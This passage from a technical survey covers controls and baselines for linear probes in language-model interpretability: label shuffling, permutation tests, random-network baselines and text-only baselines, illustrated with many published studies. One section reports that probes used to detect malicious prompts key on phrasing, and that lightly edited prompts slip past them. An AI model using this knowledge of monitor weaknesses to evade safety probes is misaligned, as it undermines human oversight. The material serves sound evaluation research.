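The probes in *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) distinguish three states of the evidence available to a question-answering model. Their accuracy ranges from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models, and falls to an average of 0.332 with shuffled labels. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels. This is correct if it means only that the labels are somehow related to the hidden states.

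*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion. Its probes predict whether a model will answer medical questions correctly, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC across layers is 0.488, which the paper takes as proof that the probes detect correctness and "not spurious structure in the hidden states". This does not follow, because a probe that relied on spurious structure would also fall to 0.5. For example, if questions about rare diseases are harder, a probe could predict correctness by recognizing only the topic, and shuffling the labels would break that link too.

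In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of five pretrained networks to identify which of two datasets a recording of brain activity (EEG) came from. All five probes had an AUROC of 1.000, and shuffling the labels reduced it to between 0.488 and 0.506. Zare stresses that differences in equipment, processing or population could each explain the perfect score. If a study took its patients from one dataset and its healthy participants from the other, a probe could diagnose everyone correctly from those differences alone and still pass the shuffled-label control.

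*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about models' explanations of themselves, more accurately describes the control as a test of whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. The control is therefore useful for detecting programming errors and lucky results on small samples.

### Shuffling within groups

Researchers can make shuffling more informative by permuting labels only among examples with the same value of a nuisance variable. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 short questions correctly and 40 of 100 long ones. A probe that predicts correctness from length alone has an AUROC of 0.71. Shuffling all 200 labels together reduces the AUROC to about 0.5, so the probe looks impressive by comparison. Shuffling separately within the short and the long questions preserves the two success rates, so the AUROC stays at about 0.71 and the probe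 does no better than its control.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this method on chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before answering. They copied the hidden state of each token in a chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels on 25 tasks. Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed by detecting a state's position in the chain.

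They tested for this with two controls. The first was a control task that assigned random labels by position instead of by word, so all states at a position shared one label. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The table gives average AUROCs for the layers the paper focuses on.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
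| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity over one label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity over shuffling within positions | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The shuffled labels are the better test for position effects because they preserve the actual success rate at each position. Scores of 0.552 and 0.532 on this control show that these rates contribute little to the real result. The real labels scored higher than the shuffled ones for all 50 combinations of task and model, although the difference was only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgement task.

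The control does not hold question difficulty fixed, because it shuffles labels across questions. If most states recover the answer to an easy question and few recover the answer to a hard one, a probe that recognizes easy questions will beat the control. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested probes only on questions outside their training data, but signs of difficulty may be similar across questions. They could not have shuffled within both question and position, since each combination contains only one state. Shuffling within each question, among states from the same broad part of the chain, would come closer to holding both fixed. The controls also reused the regularization strength chosen for the real labels, and tuning it separately might have raised the control scores somewhat.

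Shuffling labels within groups of similar items can hold several nuisance variables fixed. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether the vectors a small language model uses to score possible next tokens reflect categories of meaning. It shuffles labels within groups of tokens that are similar in frequency, length, vector norm, character type and other features. Finer groups control for more but leave fewer labels to swap. When most groups contain only one label, the shuffled data are almost identical to the real data, so a probe will do little or no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, even if the signal is genuine.

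### Running a permutation test

A single shuffle gives one score, which may be high or low by luck. A permutation test repeats the shuffle many times and counts how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. If this happens *b* times in B shuffles, then

p = (1 + *b*) / (1 + B)

The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 per category, so even a score on the real labels that beats all 20 has p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If a researcher ran two such tests and applied a Bonferroni correction, which would halve the threshold, neither test could reach significance with fewer than 39 shuffles.

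The researcher has to train a new probe for every shuffle. A common shortcut, the item bootstrap, keeps the trained probe and resamples only the examples it is scored on, so it ignores chance variation in training. *Excess Separability*, which tests whether hidden states reveal that a model saw a benchmark during training, compared the two approaches on simulated data. The bootstrap produced false alarms in up to 9% of cases, compared with 2% for a permutation test with newly trained probes.

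Any choice that depends on the labels, such as the layer or regularization strength, should also be repeated for each shuffle, as should any correction estimated from the data. In the medical study, the shuffled AUROC averaged 0.488 across all layers, but the best layer averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622 in one case. The real scores of 0.71 to 0.77 are higher than all of these. But a real score of 0.60 from the best layer would look convincing if compared only with the 0.488 average, even though shuffled labels can produce a higher score.

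When all examples in a group share a label, a permutation test has to shuffle the labels by group. Suppose a study has 1,000 hidden states from ten questions, and all states from a question share a label. If five questions are positive, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so p cannot be below 1/252, or about 0.004. Shuffling the 1,000 labels individually would treat the states as independent and could make the result look far more certain than it is.

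*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of how diagnostic evidence bears on causal questions, accounts for such groups. Its examples are grouped into scenarios, and each example has one of four labels. For each scenario, the test draws a random permutation of the four labels and applies it to every example in that scenario, so examples there that shared a label still do. It does this 1,000 times and trains a new classifier each time. Where the study tunes the regularization, it repeats the tuning for every permutation.

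Shuffling labels in groups can also reveal leakage. If hidden states from one question appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can memorize that question's label. Shuffling state by state doesn't reveal this, because the score falls to chance despite the leakage. If all states from a question receive the same random label, the score stays high, as it does in a control task.

Shuffling may also change more than the researcher intends. *What Would Falsify It?* compares pairs of answer options and shuffles the options separately for each question, which creates many more distinct pairs than the real data contain. In 200 shuffles of each data split, the control never had less usable information than the real analysis, so it was not unfairly weak. The paper still reports the difference in the number of distinct pairs, because its design does not remove it.

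*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains many probes on real labels and many on shuffled ones, then compares the two sets of accuracies with a t-test. With enough probes, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the study counts a probe as successful only if its average accuracy is also at least 5% higher than the average with shuffled labels.

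## Random networks as a baseline

A random-network baseline randomizes some or all of the network's weights instead of shuffling the labels, then trains the same kind of probe on the real labels. Probes often perform well on untrained networks, so this baseline is usually harder to beat than chance or shuffled labels.

### Why probes work on untrained networks

Suppose all of a network's weights are random, including its embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any layer processes them. The vector for "run" is then arbitrary, but it is the same in every sentence, and with hundreds of dimensions it is unlikely to resemble any other word's vector. A probe can therefore memorize a part-of-speech tag for each word, which is enough for a high score because most words nearly always have the same tag.

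Random layers blur information about word identity without removing it. Multiplying vectors by a large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them, so different words stay distinguishable. In a transformer, the residual connections also help preserve these differences. The random layers add some context as well. If the weights are small, random attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens it can reach, so each hidden state receives a rough average of the surrounding words.

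Trained embeddings give a probe more information than random ones, even if the researcher randomizes the layers. Training gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings or grammatical roles, which lets a probe label words that never appeared in its own training data.

### Early results on sentence encoders

Much of the early evidence comes from sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, probed several encoders for ten properties, using 100,000 training sentences per property. One was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions. It took pretrained word vectors as input and built the sentence vector from the largest value in each dimension across all positions. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the properties.

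| Property | Average of the word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained to judge entailment | Trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 81.9 |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 54.8 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 75.4 |

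Probes on the untrained encoder were more accurate than probes on the entailment encoder for all ten properties. Yet entailment training gave the best results on practical tasks such as classifying sentiment, so it had taught the encoder something the ten probes did not detect. Translation training helped with grammar but made it much harder to tell which words a sentence contained.

The gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, trained probes on all, 10% or 1% of a set of labelled sentences. The probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, which are 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table compares the first layer of an untrained LSTM with random embeddings to the first layer of a bidirectional language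 model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Probe training data | Parts of speech, untrained | Parts of speech, trained | Gap | Supertags, untrained | Supertags, trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with enough data, a probe on the untrained network memorizes combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a word's neighbours from its hidden state, and these probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. With few labelled sentences, most combinations in the test data were not in the probe's training data, so memorizing them helps much less. With 1% of the labelled sentences, the probe on the untrained network reaches 74.5% accuracy, below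 the 81.8% that comes from giving each word its most frequent tag.

In most of their trained models, probes tagged parts of speech better from the first layer than from the second. Their untrained network showed the same pattern, at 93.7% against 90.5%, so the architecture may be enough to produce it. This casts doubt on the common practice of treating such a difference as a sign that training assigns this information to the lower layer.

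Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, compared three kinds of random encoder with two well-known trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought, on ten practical tasks. The best random encoder for each task scored an average of 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on labelled entailment data, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. Picking the best of three for each task slightly favours the random encoders, and SkipThought used older word vectors. Still, the results suggest that most of the trained encoders' performance came from the word vectors.

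A baseline needs the same number of dimensions as the encoder it is compared with. Otherwise, the trained encoder could beat the baseline just because it is wider. In one study, a probe given averages of 300-dimensional word vectors identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 87.5% accuracy. Randomly projecting the same word vectors into 4,096 dimensions before combining them raised accuracy to 97.1%. A wider vector gives the probe more parameters, and a nonlinear expansion can make classes easier to separate with a linear boundary.

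The two studies' results differ on one task, detecting whether a word in the sentence has been replaced with an unsuitable one. Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM reached 73.3%, which they attributed to biases in its architecture, since averaging the word vectors gave only 54.2%. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7% on the same task, no better than guessing. The two studies used different word vectors and encoder sizes, so the architecture alone does not explain the earlier result.

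### Testing against many random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they had not corrected for the number of tests, a standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to predict emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks by running complete analyses on networks that cannot contain the mechanism being studied.

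The paper's demonstration uses a version of BERT with fully random weights and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. It averages each sentence's hidden states and finds the directions in which these averages vary most. Several directions correlate with whether the review is positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe performs better than chance. The demonstration deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests, which, according to the paper, would probably remove these correlations. The paper describes a more troubling case, in which a result is large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would give.

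The paper proposes a hypothesis test to detect such results. The researcher runs the analysis on the trained network to get a score, then repeats the whole analysis, including training the probe, on each of B random networks. The p-value comes from the permutation-test formula, with random networks in place of shuffled labels, so it cannot be below 1/(B + 1), or about 0.0099 for 100 networks. Using fewer networks makes the test less likely to detect a difference but does not increase its false-alarm rate. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 239 networks for any layer to reach significance.

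Many studies use only one random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in individual coordinates of the hidden state, reports scores of 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for versions with random weights. It attributes the excess over 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. The trained models score much higher than the random ones, but with one random network per model, this test could not give a p-value below 0.5.

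*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation.

The sentiment probes use averaged hidden states from 1,000 IMDb sentences. Every layer of pretrained BERT beats random guessing by a wide margin, but none differs significantly from the fully random networks. If the threshold was the usual 0.05, at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer. The trained network's advantage grows in the later layers, so there may be a real effect that the test was too weak to confirm.

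The part-of-speech probes use the hidden states of individual tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaks in BERT's middle layers, the only ones that significantly beat the random networks. Even there, the improvement over random networks is much smaller than the improvement over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available from the embeddings and survives random layers.

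The third task is to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random networks keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45, which is about 100 standard deviations above random guessing. The random blocks lower R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, although the paper describes the improvement across layers as slight. Both can be true because, if random networks all score nearly the same, even a small difference amounts to many standard deviations.

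The paper concludes that the model learns to encode location beyond what its embeddings contain. Supporting this conclusion requires comparing the final layers with the embeddings as well as with the random blocks, because a trained network that only preserved the embeddings' 0.45 would still beat the random blocks' 0.38.

Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features that people can try to interpret, face a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated interpretability scores for these features were often similar for trained and random networks.

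### What "random" can mean

If the Pythia experiment had also randomized the embeddings, the baseline would have lost whatever geographic information they had learned, and much of the 0.45 would have counted as an effect of training. Researchers therefore have to report which parts of the network they randomized. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options, each suited to a different question.

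| What the researcher changes | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| All weights, including the embeddings | Did training of any part of the network improve the score? |
| All blocks, but not the embeddings | Did the blocks learn anything that improves on the embeddings passed through random blocks? |
| One block | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
| The hidden states, by a random rotation | Does the result depend on individual coordinates? |
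| The stage of training, by using an early checkpoint | What did later training add? |

Even when two baselines randomize the same parts, the size of the random weights matters. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings and draws the weight matrices inside the blocks from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It varies σ, with 0.02 as the usual default. One version leaves the scaling factors in the normalization steps at 1, and another draws them at random too. Smaller weights generally make the blocks add less to each token's vector, so the hidden states stay closer to the embeddings. This probably makes the baseline stronger for properties of single words.

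Resetting a single block is a more local test, but it can be misleading when probing later layers. The blocks above it were trained on the original block's output, so a lower score may partly reflect how badly they handle unfamiliar input.

A random rotation has no effect on an ordinary linear probe at the same layer. If Q is the rotation and A the probe's weight matrix, then

A*h* = (AQᵀ)(Q*h*)

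so a probe with weights AQᵀ makes exactly the same predictions from the rotated states. The usual penalty on the squared size of the weights doesn't change either. A tie with this baseline is therefore guaranteed and says nothing about training. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual coordinates, such as those in *The Signs Were Always There*, because it mixes the coordinates together.

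Probing a network at several checkpoints shows when a property becomes readable. Conneau and colleagues probed their translation encoders after every pass through the training data. Accuracy on most properties levelled off early, and accuracy on sentence length fell, while translation quality kept improving. So an early checkpoint could match the final network on many of the probes despite translating worse.

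### Random probes and random projections

Some studies report a "random" control that leaves the trained network intact. These controls do not test whether training contributed to the score.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction in hidden states that separates test prompts from ordinary use. Its control replaces the learned direction with random ones, which give AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer of six models. An average of 0.5 is guaranteed because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and both directions are equally likely. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative because it shows that a random direction rarely separates the prompts. A direction that detected only a difference in style between the two prompt collections would also beat random directions, so the control cannot rule out an artifact of the test data, although the paper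 takes it as evidence against one.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) probes language models for factors that affect blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally. One of its controls trains the probe on a random 64-dimensional projection of the trained model's hidden states. The original probes generally do better, which shows that the compression loses useful information. The compressed states still come from the trained model, so the control cannot separate what the model learned from what its architecture passes along even without training.

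### Interpreting a win or a tie

If a probe does better on a trained network than on random ones, training made the property easier for the probe to read, but the property may still be obvious from the text. When Conneau and colleagues trained an encoder to reproduce its input, a probe predicted the sentence's length category with 99.1% accuracy, against 73.3% for the untrained encoder, but counting the words gives 100%. Similarly, a predictor that uses only the spelling of place names provides a separate baseline for the Pythia result.

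A probe may score the same on a trained network and a random one even if the trained network holds more of the information, because the probe can reach that score in different ways. Zhang and Bowman's experiments suggest this, since a near-tie on parts of speech became a gap of 20 points once the probe had less data to memorize. Wieting and Kiela's advice to compare an encoder with a random version of itself is therefore more useful when the study also varies the amount of probe training data.

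Training can also remove information that a random network keeps, or make it harder for a probe to read, as translation training did with word identity. If a trained network loses information this way but gains other information from context, a probe on its hidden states may only match the random baseline. A probe given both networks' hidden states would still do better than one given only the random network's.

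## Baselines built from the input alone

A random network may lose information that is plain in the text, such as sentence length. An input-only baseline, which is given the text but no hidden states, can use that information directly. It also requires no access to the network, so anyone can add one to a published study whose inputs, labels and data splits are public. The hard decision is how capable to make the baseline.

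### From text length to fine-tuned readers

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) probes language models for whether a prompt is unsafe and includes four simple baselines. The first uses only the number of characters in the prompt. The second uses TF-IDF, which gives each word in the vocabulary a number that is high if the word is frequent in that prompt and rare in the others. A logistic regression learns a weight for each word and predicts the label from the weighted sum, just as a linear probe does with the numbers in a hidden state. The third baseline adds pairs of adjacent words (word n-grams). The fourth, which performed best, replaces words with sequences of three to five characters (character n-grams).

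Researchers can also pick facts about the input by hand, such as the year a question mentions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several that help predict whether a model will answer a question wrongly. A model may be better at science than at history, so the topic alone helps predict its errors. A model that guesses on a two-option question has a 50% chance of being right. Some answer keys are incomplete, so correct answers are marked wrong more often in some topics than in others. Since a hand-picked list may miss some shortcuts, Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect from the score achieved with question-side information alone, and subtract this estimate from the full predictor's score.

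Stronger baselines also use information learned from other text. Averaged pretrained word vectors let a classifier handle words missing from its labelled examples. A frozen sentence encoder also takes word order into account. A language model fine-tuned on the labelled examples adapts its weights to the task and is usually the strongest of these baselines.

Even a capable language model needs to learn which cues in the text predict the answer. In *Confidence Without Cause*, the study of physics shortcuts, a TF-IDF classifier had an AUROC of about 0.65, while a language model that judged the problems without any training examples scored 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. Outperforming that language model is therefore weak evidence that the answer can't be predicted from the text.

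An average over several properties can also hide a tie on one of them. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probes three models for the kind of reasoning step they are writing. The probes beat the best word-count classifier overall, but the classifier was slightly ahead on decomposition (breaking a problem into parts). Models write this step in stock phrases that are easy to spot.

### Four published claims against a text baseline

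Garg used input-only baselines to re-examine four influential probing studies. For each study, Garg trained several linear and nonlinear predictors on simple input features, using the same training data as the probe where possible, and kept the one that did best on validation data. Its score serves as the floor for the probe's score.

Outside Othello, the ceiling is unknown, because predicting a city's location from its name requires knowledge that the probe's training data cannot supply. Garg set the ceiling to 1, the highest possible value, which can only understate the share of headroom recovered. A better text reader would raise the floor, which would also lower the share. Because the shares are approximate, Garg compares raw scores when a probe is close to its floor.

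In the first study, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave the language model Llama-2 news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks. Linear probes on the last token of each name or headline predicted coordinates or dates for examples outside the probes' training data. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the model represents space and time. Scores were lowest for places in New York City. The largest model did best there, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form a spatial model of the city. Garg's baseline uses only how often each sequence of two to four characters occurs in a name. The first three columns of the table give R².

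| Names | Floor from spelling | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
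| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name predicts much about its location, but the probes do much better than the spelling baseline on the world and US datasets, so the claim that the model has a map is still supported there. In New York City, names often contain a borough or a number. The baseline's 95% confidence interval there is 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the larger model's score and is entirely above the smaller model's. The larger model may do better only because it makes better use of the same cues. The New York result therefore doesn't support the claim that the model has a map of the city, though it doesn't rule one out.

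The baseline's score also depends on how the researchers split the data. A spelling baseline may do badly on entertainment titles because each creator's titles are kept together in either the training or the test data, so cues specific to one creator's titles cannot help with another's.

In the second study, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed their Othello network, Othello-GPT, for whether each square was black, white or empty. In the setting Garg examines, nonlinear probes reached accuracies of 0.88 to 0.98 and linear probes 0.76 to 0.79. The researchers concluded that the network had developed a model of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then showed that linear probes do much better with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

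Garg built three baselines of increasing strength, none of which simulates how discs flip. Always guessing the most common state scores 0.46. For the black-and-white labels, the first baseline uses the move number and the square's position and scores 0.62. The second adds information about recent moves and scores 0.66, and the third adds who placed each disc and when, and scores 0.80. Garg retrained the probes on fewer positions than the original studies used. The linear black-and-white probe scored 0.74, which is below the strongest baseline and covers 33% of the gap between the weakest baseline and a perfect score. A nonlinear probe scored 0.89, covering 72% of the gap above the weakest baseline but 45% of the gap above the strongest. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 0.99, covering 96% and 92% of the corresponding gaps.

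The gain over the baseline supports the same conclusion. When Garg added hidden states to the baseline's disc-placement features, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 0.001 for the labels black and white but rose by 0.18 for the labels "mine" and "theirs". The network therefore represents the effect of flips relative to the player whose turn it is, in a form that a linear probe for black and white cannot use.

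The third study, by Marks and Tegmark (2023), reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction. Probes trained on one collection of statements often worked on another. Garg's baseline, which uses n-grams of words and characters, was near chance on most of the collections, including statements about which country a city is in (0.46). But it scored 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller. A high probe score within either of these collections is therefore very weak evidence that a model represents truth. Transfer is much better evidence, because after training on both number collections, the baseline scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97.

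The last study, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), probed Llama-2-Chat 13B for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 after a prompt that asked the model about the user. The researchers took this as evidence that the model forms an internal picture of the person. Garg's n-gram classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the conversations, and each probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's confidence interval. Chen, Wu and colleagues steered the model with a second set of probes, which scored below the classifier on every attribute.

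Language models had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text was meant to reveal those attributes. Some of the classifier's accuracy came from the style of the model that wrote the text. When Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 on the three attributes that allowed this test. The published accuracies don't settle whether the probed model represents the user internally, because the text made the task too easy.

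### Detecting training data without looking at the model

In some studies, an input-only baseline has overturned the results of a line of research. Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data, which could help detect copyright infringement or leaked test questions. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight datasets for testing membership inference methods. On all eight, "blind" classifiers that never query the model beat the best reported method.

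On the WikiMIA dataset, a classifier that sees only the text can identify a model's training texts better than methods with access to the model, because the two groups of texts come from different periods. The training texts are Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017, and the others are pages from after the start of 2023. A rule that only checks whether a text mentions a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. At the same false-alarm rate, a word-count classifier identified 94.7%, while the best method with access to a model identified 43.2%.

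Careful matching did not remove the problem. Another dataset contained only books published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg, the site that hosts them, had changed the format of its prefaces between the two rounds of collection. For example, links ending in ".htm" now ended in ".html". The blind classifier identified 55.1% of the training texts at a 1% false alarm rate, three times the best published result. Even without the formatting cues, it identified 16.6%.

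On some datasets the blind classifier was only slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 79.9% against 79.6% in one case. A method that scores below the blind classifier may still use some information about membership that the classifier lacks, which Das and colleagues did not measure. They are still right that these evaluations cannot establish membership leakage, because differences between the two sets of texts could produce the published scores.

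Probes on hidden states have the same problem. *Excess Separability* discusses a probe by Liu and colleagues that had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. Its AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, where the questions used in training and those left out came from the same source. The drop suggests that much of the first score came from differences in the text. But the questions appeared only once or twice in these models' training, so there may also have been less for a probe to detect.

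### Removing the textual evidence

Researchers can edit the text and see whether the probe's output changes, instead of measuring how well the text alone predicts the label. *False Sense of Security* uses such edits to test probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but a simple n-gram classifier mostly exceeded 95%, which suggested that the probes might be detecting phrasing.

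The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased these prompts without changing their harmless content, the figure rose to 83% to 100%. The probes also flagged as malicious 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

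These results show convincingly that the probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary, but the hidden states may still contain information about harm. The harmless training examples came from collections of everyday instructions and questions, which differ in style from the malicious examples, so a probe could separate the two without using that information. A probe trained with the edited prompts as harmless examples would be more likely to use it.

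### When the baseline misses nuisance information

When a baseline is weak, nuisance information it misses is counted as part of the probe's advantage. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the hidden states of 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of other experiences, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00. An independent review tried baselines such as keyword counts, which reached at most 0.73, and concluded that the separation was not due to vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, averaged the pretrained vectors of the words in each sentence and got 0.85 to 0.88, closing about half the gap between the earlier baselines and the probe.

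Stories about grief share many words with each other even if the word "grief" never appears. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) probed Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotions using stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written from the same instructions. Averaged word vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

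The language models still had some clear advantages. Their pain directions separated pain from intense positive experiences in every model, while the averaged vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71. Both original studies also reported effects on behaviour, which no text baseline can test.

Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec to build stronger baselines for the world places that Gurnee and Tegmark used. Wikipedia2Vec provides vectors for both words and whole Wikipedia articles. Each place's article has its own vector, so places that share a name can be told apart.

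| Predictor of world coordinates | R², latitude | R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Average of fastText word vectors | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Average of Wikipedia2Vec word vectors | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia2Vec vector for the place's article | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Probe on Llama-2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Average location of places in the true country | 0.96 | 0.97 |

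The last row uses a slightly larger set of places than the others. The Llama-2 7B probe closes 70% of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score of 1. If the baseline were 0.79, the probe would close about half of the gap. Barenholtz acknowledges that the better baseline has an unfair advantage, because it starts with the name already matched to the right place and was trained on Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Barenholtz therefore presents it as proof that fixed word associations can support such predictions, rather than as a like-for-like comparison.

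### When the baseline repeats the network's work

The predictor in the last row of the table uses only each place's country, yet it beats every probe. If a researcher counts the country as nuisance information, no probe beats the baseline. But a place's country is a large part of its location. Barenholtz replies that a map should also order places within a country, which Llama-2 does poorly. Within countries, its predictions correlate with the true latitudes at 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. That is a reasonable standard, but a defender of the original claim could equally say that the model had to work out the country from the place's name, and the scores cannot settle whether the country is a nuisance or part of the answer.

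If an input-only baseline is made strong enough, comparing a probe with it becomes uninformative. A program that runs Llama-2 on a text and applies a probe to the hidden states takes only the text as input, so it is itself an input-only predictor. A sufficiently powerful baseline can therefore match any probe by repeating the network's computation. In Othello, a baseline that simulated the flips would score 1, so no probe could beat it, even though the network does compute the flips.

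If a probe only ties with a fine-tuned language model given the same text, the tie shows only that the information is in the text, which is true of anything the network computes from it. A tie with a word-count baseline is more damaging because it shows that the property was available with hardly any processing. The fine-tuned model is still the right comparison for someone deciding which of two monitors to install. But when the claim is about what the network computes, adjusting for this baseline may remove the computation under study.

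This risk is smaller when the labels depend on a particular model. Seo and colleagues criticize a dataset called SelfAware, which is meant to test whether models know what they know. Some of its questions have no definite answer, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", and the label is the same for a small model, a large one and a human. A good reader could in principle predict every label, so a successful probe is not evidence of self-knowledge. Labels for whether a given model knows a particular fact do depend on the model. A separate reader can learn from them which topics the model is weak on, but has little way of knowing which individual facts the model has missed.

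*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* shows that a feature can be a sensible control for one property and an absurd one for another. Its 784 questions fall into three categories: well-known facts from before the model's training cutoff, obscure facts from before it, and facts from after it. The study compares its probes with four baselines. The first uses TF-IDF, and the second uses simple numerical features of the text. The third adds the subject area to those numerical features, and the fourth, the most generous, also adds the question's category.

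The category is a rough measure of difficulty when predicting whether Qwen3 1.7B will answer correctly. The model got 62.2% of the well-known questions right, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those from after the cutoff. The probe beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 percentage points overall, and lost to it by 2.5 points on the obscure questions. The study chose the best of 29 layers but only the best of four baselines, which slightly favours the probe, so such margins are weak evidence.

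When the probe instead predicts whether a question falls before or after the cutoff, the category is the label, so a baseline given the category scores 1.000. No probe could beat that score, whatever the hidden states contained. The study reports the score but excludes it from the comparison.

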